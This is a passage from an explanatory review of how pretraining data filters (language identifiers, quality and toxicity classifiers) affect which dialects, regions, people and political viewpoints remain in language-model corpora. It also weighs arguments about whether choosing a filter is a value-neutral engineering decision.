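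To account for such differences, Lucy and colleagues ran regressions that controlled for topic, page length, type of owner and whether a site came from one of five mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand). Asian sites still had the lowest scores from all four language identifiers, between 0.07 and 0.17 standard deviations below comparable African sites. The gap for fastText was 0.15 standard deviations, somewhat less than the effect of halving a page's length.

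The researchers found two causes when they examined paragraphs that the identifiers had labelled as non-English. Some were in English but full of unfamiliar names of people, products or places. Others were in another language, often because the site printed a translation beside the English. Removing a bilingual page is not exactly a mistake if a developer wants only English, but it also discards the English text. The regressions did not separate the two causes. They also excluded pages that fastText gave an English score of 0.5 or less, so the full loss could be larger.

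The quality classifiers showed no such pattern. With GPT-3's mix, news sites and cleaning and repair services differed by almost one standard deviation, while the differences between continents were all below 0.1. By the study's estimates, three of the four classifiers would score an American site slightly lower than an Asian one with the same topic, length and type of owner.

National income, as the study measured it, did not matter either. Three filters showed a weak link between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and its scores, but no significant link remained without China, which has a very large economy and low scores. The study used total GDP, which can be high even where most people are poor, so it can't show whether filters favour countries where people are richer.

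### What is known about newer classifiers

Some of these older filters are still in use. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb, FineWeb's developers used Gopher's rules and required a fastText English score of at least 0.65. The looser of the fastText cut-offs that Lucy and colleagues used was similar, at 0.68, so their findings about Asian sites probably apply to FineWeb too.

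No published test of the newer quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, appears to compare writers by occupation, wealth or location. But Deas and colleagues included both in their tests of African American Language, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly favours some subjects, with science near the top.

The closest thing to a replication is *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which studies topics and formats. The researchers had a large language model assign each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, news article or comment section. They then trained small classifiers to do the same for a corpus of 200 billion tokens, and examined the 29 billion tokens that each quality classifier ranked highest.

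Both classifiers favoured politics, health, science and history as topics, and reference articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums as formats. FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the mix of topics more than DCLM's, which kept far more pages about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model trained on both corpora, likewise describes DCLM's text as more diverse and conversational.

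Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each classifier's benefit comes from changing this mix. They trained models on randomly chosen pages with the same shares of topics and formats as the filtered text. Without a quality classifier, the average benchmark score was 51.6%.

| Classifier | Score with the classifier | Score with random pages in the same mix | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
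| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 53.8% | 84% |
| DCLM | 55.1% | 52.8% | 35% |

By this measure, FineWeb-Edu's classifier works mostly as a filter for topic and format, much as Lucy and colleagues concluded about older filters. DCLM's classifier gets most of its benefit from choosing between pages of the same topic and format. Those choices could depend on accuracy, spelling, style or something that varies with who the writer is. The study did not look at writers.

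Favouring a register does not always improve benchmark scores. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of several registers, using up to 100 billion tokens per model. News, which three of the four older classifiers favoured most, produced one of the weaker models. Opinion pieces and reviews did considerably better, behind only instructions and descriptions. No single register did as well as the full mixture, so these results do not show that a developer should leave news out.

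The benchmarks also do not measure some losses. The model trained on song lyrics and poems scored among the worst, but Myntti and colleagues note that none of their nine benchmarks measures poetic ability. A developer who tunes a filter on such benchmarks would see no drop in scores from removing all the poetry.

Filters could also remove stories told from one person's point of view. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored passages from about 3.7 million documents in an open corpus for features of storytelling. Personal blogs, reviews, comment sections, creative writing and Reddit text were often written from a personal point of view, while Wikipedia rarely was. A filter that selects pages resembling Wikipedia might therefore remove much of this writing, although the study did not test any filters.

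*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) adds region labels to FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, which should make it easier to test newer classifiers by place. Since FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a researcher could use the labels to calculate what share of each region's pages its classifier kept. The labels come from web addresses and cover only 26% of the documents. Even the most confident labels matched the page's declared region in only 41% of the cases checked. They also cannot show which pages the earlier language filters and heuristic rules removed.

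## Whether filtering narrows the range of viewpoints

Filters that favour some topics and registers may or may not also remove opinions. People who say that filtering narrows the range of viewpoints could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Filters remove some opinions more than others. Testing this takes pages labelled by opinion and a retention rate for each opinion, ideally with topic and register held constant.
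- The filtered corpus holds fewer perspectives. This takes a measure of variety, applied before and after filtering.
- A model trained on the filtered corpus expresses fewer perspectives. This takes two models that differ only in the filter, each answering the same contested questions many times.

A filter can favor one viewpoint and still make a corpus more varied. Suppose 80% of a corpus's pages on rent limits support them and 20% oppose them, and a filter keeps 10% of the supporting pages and 40% of the opposing ones. The remaining pages are evenly split, so the corpus is more varied than before. A model trained on it might still give the same answer every time because of how its developer trained it afterwards.

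### Whose names the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared filters on the same web text and counted the people it mentioned. They first reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight types of methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. They then tested seven filters: two lists of offensive words, three toxicity classifiers, and two quality classifiers modelled on GPT-3's.

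The text came from five samples of an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program matched people's names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, that records gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. The researchers grouped these mentions by the person's gender and by origin, either Western or "post-colonial". The post-colonial group includes minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

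| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
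| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference set | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters make under-represented groups even rarer. But the effect on the overall balance is small. By these figures, C4's word list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The effect was probably larger in C4 itself, because the experiment removed single sentences while C4's developers dropped the whole page.

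The quality classifiers had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. With OpenWebText as the reference set, women's share of mentions rose to 24.7%. The paper doesn't establish why. The classifiers also didn't selectively remove harmful sentences. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters flagged, so harmful sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text.

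The harm filters removed some material that developers meant to remove. Among Western women, for example, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The profanity-check filter flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged.

None of this evidence measures opinions, since an article praising a female politician and one attacking her both count as a mention of a woman. C4's blocklist removed inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian people. That doesn't measure opinions either, but removing pages on a subject probably removes some of the views people hold about it.

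### The political leaning of training corpora

Comparing opinions before and after filtering requires labeling the pages by opinion. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model to label random documents from several corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The corpora included those used to train OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Most of the neutral documents had no political content.

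| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| Dolma | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |

Dolma and Dolmino allow something close to a before-and-after comparison. OLMo 2's developers used Dolma for most of pretraining, then switched to Dolmino, which they had filtered more strictly for quality. Political documents are slightly more common in Dolmino than in Dolma, and their balance is a little further to the left.

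A corpus can keep nearly the same proportion of right-leaning text and still lose much of the variety within it. Between Dolma and Dolmino, the sources changed more than the political balance did. Among the 25 largest source sites, news outlets supplied 7% of Dolma's right-leaning documents and 1% of Dolmino's, while their share of left-leaning documents rose from 11% to 14%. Dolma includes some text from established conservative publications such as *National Review* and *The Spectator*. Dolmino's right-leaning text comes almost entirely from blogs and sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research.

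The comparison does not isolate the effect of a quality filter, because Dolma had also been filtered and Dolmino is a new mixture with a different balance of sources. The labels are also unreliable. In a test on news articles, the Llama model wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. This ratio of 2.6 is about the same as the ratios in the table, so mislabelled neutral pages could account for much of the apparent imbalance. Ceron and colleagues found a lean in the same direction when they instead counted articles from news outlets of known leaning, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size of the imbalance remains uncertain.

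For the newer OLMo 3, Ceron and colleagues examined whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as restricting migration or expanding environmental protection. The stances of different pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96, but the two least curated corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, differed significantly from OLMo 3's on foreign policy and economic policy. The researchers conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics, mostly changing how strongly it leans on some issues. This is evidence against a large shift along the left–right axis, but uncommon opinions could disappear without changing an average.

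*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports a similar lean in C4 across 15 topics. The lean was strong on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. These results describe C4 after filtering, so the lean could have come from the web, the crawl or the filters.

Crawling also affects the range of viewpoints in training data. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 18.5% of sites with politically mixed American audiences block OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of sites with strongly partisan audiences on either side. The pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly partisan sites rose by 12%, although they do not claim that blocking caused the rise.

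The shift is larger among state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for pages from government-funded or government-run outlets. Among these pages in the English crawls, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They applied 2025 labels to every year, which explains part of the rise, but with 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. They attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media made up about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of FineWeb-2's Uyghur pages, and more than half of those Uyghur pages came from controlled outlets.

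Gururangan and colleagues found that a GPT-3-style quality filter scored unreliable news as highly as reliable news, so a quality classifier may do little to correct such a shift. They also found a correlation between school newspapers' scores and the local Republican vote, but this is not evidence about how the filter scores opinions.

### Whether training data changes the opinions a model expresses

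Experiments show that changing the training text can change the opinions a model expresses. Li, Haider and colleagues summarise an early example, a 2023 study by Shangbin Feng and others, as finding that models reflected the political biases of their pretraining corpora and carried them into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

In a more recent test, described in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 additional pretraining, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each copy the same ordinary post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those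 of a model without the extra pretraining.

If the extra text had no effect, each version should have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model did so almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the one with the most training on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The effect was weaker in other languages.

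This is good evidence that opinions in pretraining text can survive post-training. But the researchers added text concentrated on one viewpoint, late in training, to a model trained on little Chinese. A quality filter removes pages throughout a corpus, usually on many subjects, so its effect on any particular opinion could be much smaller. The experiment also measured which way the answers leaned, not how many different positions the model would express.

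Correlations between corpora and models are weaker evidence. Across the eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's stances and those of its training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found that models' leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases matched their training corpora but did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys. But the corpora in Ceron's study agree so closely with one another that a model would correlate with almost any of them. That correlation therefore can't show that training on a different corpus would have produced a model with different stances.

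Other researchers have varied the filter, or the text it would remove, but they measured toxicity rather than the range of viewpoints. Longpre and colleagues (2023) tested quality and toxicity filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that leaving toxic text in can even make a model easier to clean up later. Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

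*E*ᵢ = the maximum, over all other concepts *j*, of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where *v*ᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Changing a highly entangled concept also disturbs its neighbours. In very small artificial models, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

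They then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. With more 4chan text, the models produced more toxic output but became better at detecting toxicity. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations also distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the toxic direction, models trained with some 4chan text ended up less toxic than models trained without it, but too much 4chan text reversed this benefit.

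The same reasoning might apply to viewpoints. A model trained on little text from one side of an argument may represent that side poorly, and users may then find it hard to get the model to express that side's views. But this is speculation, because the experiment dealt with abusive language, which is closer to a register than to an opinion.

A quality filter could well affect the opinions a model expresses, because filters change the mix of pages in the training data and that mix can change what a model says. But this link is inferred, and none of these experiments shows which opinions a filter suppresses, or by how much. FineWeb's developers have already trained two models that differ only in the educational filter, so a direct test would be fairly simple. Someone could ask both models the same contested questions, before and after identical post-training.

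### Post-training as a rival explanation

A chatbot's uniform answers are poor evidence about the effects of filtering, because post-training alone can make answers uniform. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed OLMo 3 through the stages of post-training, which turn a pretrained base model into an assistant. At each stage they generated 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using the average distance between their embeddings.

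The base model's average score for variety across 15 tasks was 0.32. The two finished versions scored lower, at 0.12 for the one that reasons before answering and 0.11 for the one that answers directly. All three share the same pretraining, so filtering the pretraining data cannot explain the drop. The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate answers from two other models. Versions that skipped the imitation and preference stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

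The drop for the reasoning version was even larger, 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values. However, distance between embeddings is a crude measure of opinion, and some of the lost variety on other tasks was wrong answers. A separate test checked for logical contradictions between answers to the same PRISM prompt. The reasoning version still contradicted itself fairly often, which might mean that it expressed several positions or was incoherent. The direct version contradicted itself less often, which suggests that its positions had narrowed along with its wording.

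Studies using survey questions have also found that training on human feedback concentrates a model's answers on a few options, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026). *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that base models reflect values across countries better than post-trained models do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that post-trained models give less varied answers when they play members of a population, but are better at estimating how opinion in that population divides. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that one-sided post-training also makes other perspectives harder to elicit when a user asks for them.

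Pretraining may still determine which answer a model settles on. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They asked base models for metaphors on five topics. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave varied metaphors for time, but when the prompt opened like a reply from a cheerful assistant, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. When they fine-tuned the model on an example comparing time to a sandwich, the river remained the most common answer, at 48%. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of the example.

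Ceron and colleagues found a pattern in OLMo 3's political leanings similar to the one for metaphors. The base model leaned in the same direction as the finished models, but more weakly. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leaned further left, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining corpora.

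If post-training amplifies preferences from pretraining, a filter that made one opinion slightly more common could have a larger effect on the finished model. There is some reason to doubt this, because Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that a metaphor's frequency in pretraining text could not by itself predict whether a model would favour it. Counting the pages a filter removes for each opinion may therefore be a poor guide to which opinions the finished model expresses.

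## Whether choosing a quality filter is a neutral engineering decision

Critics argue that choosing a quality filter is more than a technical decision, because someone first has to decide what counts as a filter that works. This is a reply to developers who might accept all the evidence about dialects and registers but still regard the choice as a technical one with some unfortunate side effects.

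### The case for neutrality

Li and colleagues come closest to supplying the evidence for the first view, although they present their work as a way to compare training sets and not as a claim about neutrality. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of a raw crawl is useless for training.
2. Nobody can train on everything ever written, so some selection is unavoidable.
3. Developers can train otherwise identical models on differently filtered text and compare their scores, so personal taste need not come into it.
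4. Choosing the filter with the best scores is therefore an engineering decision.

Even critics of quality filtering, such as Gururangan and colleagues, accept that some selection is inevitable, because nobody could collect a uniform random sample of all writing. Training on all of Common Crawl would still involve selection, since the crawl favours sites that many others link to.

The third premise also has good support. Li and colleagues trained models on C4, RedPajama and DCLM with five different training settings, and DCLM came first and C4 last every time. The results held for two other model designs, one of them very different from the usual kind. A ranking this stable is evidence of a real difference between the corpora, at least on the benchmarks used.

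Human judgement was a much worse guide. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to mark 499 web pages as good or bad for training, with three people judging each page. All three agreed on 281 pages. On average, two annotators agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then tested how well each filter matched the majority's verdicts, using pairs of pages in which one was marked good and the other bad. A filter got a pair right if it scored the good page higher. One filter, which prompts a language model to assess whether a page is useful, got about 82% of pairs right, but a model trained on the pages it selected averaged only about 28.5 on DCLM's 22 main tasks. Several word-pair classifiers led to scores above 31, yet the best and worst word-pair classifiers both agreed with the annotators about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect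 that people choose pages that are too similar to one another.

This is a good reason not to pick training pages by eye. But the researchers asked the annotators to judge how useful a page would be for training, and encouraged them to look at the benchmark tasks first. The experiment therefore tested whether experts can predict benchmark gains. It could not show that benchmarks are a better standard of quality than human judgement, because the researchers checked the annotators' judgements against benchmark scores.

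### The case against

Gururangan and colleagues hold that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment" about which text is good enough to include. They were writing about GPT-3's filter, whose developers chose Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as examples of good text. Extended to newer filters, the argument is:

1. A quality classifier needs examples or instructions that define good text, and someone has to choose them.
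2. Developers who make that choice by measuring performance use benchmarks that someone also chose.
3. Common benchmarks contain little dialect or informal writing, so a filter can remove a great deal of both without lowering its scores.
4. Choosing a filter therefore involves a judgement about whose writing is worth keeping.

For the first premise, Gururangan and colleagues looked at who produces the usual reference texts. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were US presidents, and the only woman of the ten was Queen Victoria. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. These figures are less relevant to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on a language model's grades, though its developers still had to write the grading instructions.

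The researchers call such preferences a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for common and often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it. They argue that anyone who builds a corpus must adopt one, that the right one depends on the purpose of the work, and that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

Sociolinguists offer an explanation of why a preference for standard English can seem neutral. Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, draws on the language researchers Gal and Woolard's idea of "voices from nowhere": people hear the speech of a country's dominant groups as coming from no particular social position, and so take it to be neutral. Schneider adds that writing and print did much to shape national standard languages, and that countries spent heavily on schools, grammars and dictionaries to establish them. A filter that favors full sentences and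 impersonal prose rewards the conventions of edited print.

Despite this history, the conventions are useful because people from different regions can all read a shared standard, which is perhaps especially valuable for a program that answers millions of people. But the history is a reason not to treat the standard as the natural form of a language and every other variety as a faulty version of it.

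The claim that every corpus adopts an ideology is also too broad to settle much. Taken literally, it covers a rule that deletes error messages, though deleting them implies no view about how anyone should write. It is more convincing for the last step of filtering, where a classifier ranks one readable page above another. A corpus that is not perfectly general may still suit a wider range of purposes than any alternative. Gururangan and colleagues' school-newspaper results matter more to their case than the general claim does, because they show that one filter's scores rose with social advantage, in the form of local wealth and education.

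### What a benchmark score can support

The second and third premises depend on what a benchmark score means. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological tests. An intelligence test produces a score, and anyone who uses the score to choose an employee is relying on further assumptions about what it measures. They write this as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

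where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the additional assumptions and *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and".

Even the modest conclusion that a model will do equally well on new questions of the same kind requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that are sufficient: the test questions are independent of the model, they are a random sample of the questions of interest, and there are enough of them. A developer who tries many filters and keeps the one with the best scores weakens the first condition, because the test questions then influence the choice of training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this dependence doesn't always invalidate a result but can make the margin of error much wider.

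Concluding that one filter produces better models in general requires the much stronger assumption that the benchmarks represent what people will use the models for. Li and colleagues chose their 22 main tasks because these give stable scores even for small models, which is a sensible statistical reason but unrelated to which abilities matter most to users. The tasks cover areas such as reading comprehension, world knowledge and common sense, and the researchers list fairness and multilingual ability among the areas still to add.

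The choice of average also affects which filter scores higher. A version of DCLM's classifier without word pairs scored lower on the 22 tasks (40.0 against 41.0) but higher on all 53 (22.1 against 21.4). Among the reference sets that Li and colleagues rejected, GPT-3's mix did better than Wikipedia on both averages but worse on MMLU. Chance could explain some of these small gaps, and the reference set they chose came first on all three measures. Benchmarks can therefore rule out a poor filter quite convincingly, but different benchmarks would rank several of the good ones differently.

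Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. For FineWeb-Edu, that would mean claiming better performance on school-style questions, where the evidence is strong, and making no general claim about how well the model handles language. The FineWeb-Edu model's much worse predictions of tweets would count as evidence against the broader claim.

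### A neutral means to a chosen end

A middle position is that the choice of filter can be neutral even when the target it serves is not. Once a developer has stated a target and a budget, an experiment can show which of two filters gets closer to the target, without anyone's values affecting the result. But no experiment can determine what the target should be, or who should bear the harm from the filter's mistakes.

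According to Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Carl Hempel took a similar view of science. He thought that value judgements could never count as evidence for a hypothesis, but that scientists needed them to decide how much evidence was enough. Gururangan and colleagues come close to this position when they write that the appropriate ideology depends on the goals of the work.

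A small formula shows where the values enter. A developer who compares filters by average score is ranking them by

total = Σ *w*_b × (score on benchmark *b*),

where *w*_b is the weight given to each benchmark. In a plain average of 22 tasks, each has a weight of 1/22, and every ability that none of them tests has a weight of zero. If no task involves understanding AAL, the developer has given that ability no weight, probably without ever considering the matter. A developer who added ReDial, the benchmark that poses the same problems in AAL and standard English, would have to choose a weight for it, and the scores themselves could not supply one.

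The middle position fits the evidence better than the other two. It explains why DCLM's experiments are informative but don't settle the dispute. But it makes the division between means and ends look cleaner than it is, because a developer still has to choose which mistakes are acceptable after setting the target.

### Inductive risk and the threshold

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether such choices bring values into technical work. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner gave a well-known version in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

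1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work as scientists.

In Rudner's example, someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should demand much stronger evidence of safety than someone checking a sample of belt buckles for defects.

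Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method and classifying data. In one of Douglas's cases, toxicologists exposed rats to dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Experts examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and may cause unnecessary regulation, while calling them all harmless may leave the public exposed. With a given set of slides, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A better experiment could reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

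A filter's threshold involves the same trade. A loose threshold keeps more junk, and a strict one discards more useful pages. Suppose *p* is the probability that a page is useful, *J* is the cost of keeping a useless page and *U* is the cost of discarding a useful one. Keeping the page is the better choice when the expected cost of discarding it, *p* × *U*, is greater than the expected cost of keeping it, (1 − *p*) × *J*. This gives the rule

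keep the page if *p* > *J* / (*J* + *U*).

If losing a useful page is as bad as keeping a useless one, the filter should keep any page with more than a 50% chance of being useful. That threshold falls to 20% if losing a useful page is four times as bad, and rises to 80% if keeping a useless one is four times as bad. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on predictions such as those courts use to decide whether to detain defendants, uses the same reasoning to conclude that decision thresholds depend on value judgments. The stakes are much lower with web pages, since discarding one violates nobody's rights.

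The harm *U* from discarding a good page can also vary between pages. If a filter discards a good explanation of photosynthesis in standard English, thousands of similar ones probably remain, but a good page in AAL is much harder to replace.

A filter's total error count doesn't show whose writing it wrongly discards. For example, a corpus might have 1,000 useful pages, 950 in standard English and 50 in African American Language (AAL). One filter wrongly discards 95 of the standard English pages and 5 of the AAL pages, a tenth of each group. Another discards 60 and 40. Both make 100 errors, but the second removes 80% of the useful AAL pages and only about 6% of the others. An engineer can measure this difference, but deciding how much it matters requires a judgement about who should bear the errors.

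Even if a classifier never sees who wrote a page, its users still need to weigh the consequences of its mistakes if most of them fall on one dialect. Douglas discusses a similar safeguard in the rat study, where pathologists could examine slides without knowing which dose each animal had received. This prevents people from seeing what they want to see, but Douglas argues that it removes the need to weigh consequences only if mistakes are spread evenly across the groups. In the rat study they were not, because most of the borderline growths were in the animals given high doses.

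### Objections to the argument

According to Douglas, Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin objected that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to decide what to do. But Rudner argues that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Some philosophers find this unconvincing, and it seems possible to report an estimate without treating it as settled.

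Douglas adds that the people who use research never see many of the choices behind it, so they cannot weigh those risks themselves. The same is true of filtering when a company releases a model without its training data, and the model's users cannot lower the filter's threshold afterwards.

The case of filtering does not depend on who is right in this debate. Jeffrey's objection applies to a scientist who only assigns a probability, whereas a developer who discards pages has acted on one. A classifier's developers could perhaps claim to report only a score, but whoever sets the threshold could not, because the threshold determines which pages are discarded.

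A more serious difficulty is that filters do not work quite as the formula assumes. A classifier's score is not the probability that a page is useful, and a page's usefulness depends on what else is in the corpus. Developers who choose the threshold by benchmark scores also never have to assign values to *J* or *U*, because their choice of benchmarks in effect does so. If no benchmark tests a dialect, losing useful pages in that dialect does not count in the comparison, however much it matters to the people who speak it. The argument from inductive risk therefore works best as a criticism of choosing the threshold by the benchmark average alone.

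### Whether "value-laden" means "wrong"

None of this shows that any particular filter is a bad choice. Demanding stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a belt buckle is safe is an obviously good value judgement. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by stating their value judgements precisely, and that ignoring these judgements leaves part of the scientific method uncontrolled. Douglas warns that accepting a role for values does not remove the need for good arguments. For instance, wanting to include more people's writing is not evidence that a filter has kept it.

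A company building a science tutor could reasonably use FineWeb-Edu's classifier and explain why. Gururangan and colleagues suggest little more than this: that developers explain their choice of sources, even if the reason is only availability or performance. Li and colleagues did fairly well by that standard, because they published their reference set and the alternatives they rejected.

The choice of filter is harder to defend when a company presents a model as suitable for everyone. If the filter contributes to an accuracy gap like the one Yang found between AAL and standard English, the people the model serves less well had no say in what the filter selects for. A developer might still decide that the overall gain is worth it, but would need to justify that decision on grounds of fairness as well as benchmark scores.

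### Whether later training can restore what was lost

If developers could easily restore a dialect in later training, its loss in pretraining would matter much less. No published experiment appears to test this by filtering out a dialect and then trying to train it back in. Other evidence is mixed.

A strict filter does not stop a model from learning new behaviour. After Li and colleagues instruction-tuned their DCLM model, training it on examples of requests and good answers, it won 16.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers. That was more than Google's Gemma (10.4%) and slightly less than a version of Mistral (17.1%). But instructions and explanations are the kinds of text that DCLM's filter favours, so this result is weak evidence about writing that the filter removes.

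*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments filtered a chosen subject out of pretraining and measured how prediction error on that subject fell as compute increased. For models trained on unfiltered text, the error followed

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α),

where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute and α controls how quickly the error falls. With filtering, α was smaller. To give an invented example, if α is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, and if it is 0.04, by about 9%. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models therefore widens as both get bigger, so a developer cannot expect scale alone to close it. But these filters targeted a whole subject on purpose, while a quality filter leaves at least some text in most dialects, and the experiment did not include later training on the missing material.

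Later training also needs suitable text, which someone has to collect or generate. Much of the dialect text for the Arabic model Jais 3 was generated. In English, large models can already produce some AAL on request, so filtering has not removed the ability completely, though they may not do it well.

### Whether inclusion helps the people included

Whether people benefit from having their writing in a corpus depends partly on whether they agreed to it, though critics of filtering often assume that they benefit. Gururangan and colleagues did not ask permission from the students, many of them minors, whose newspaper articles they collected. They therefore used the articles only to test the filter, not to train models, and did not release the text. They note that rules about collecting public web pages are still changing and may not match what writers consider fair.

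Trying to make a corpus more representative also raises a privacy problem. Finding out whose writing a filter removes requires information about the writers, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking this on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance. A group that companies or governments already watch closely might reasonably prefer to be left out of the corpus.

The text that a more inclusive filter would keep may also represent the group poorly. Deas and colleagues' annotators doubted that native speakers had written much of the African American Language in C4, and keeping more of such text could make a model better at caricaturing the dialect.

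*Finding A Voice*, a small study by Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), tested whether AAL speakers want chatbots to use the dialect. It used 100 written conversations between a user and someone in a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's side in AAL at low, medium and high strength, giving nine versions to compare with one in standard English. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the results.

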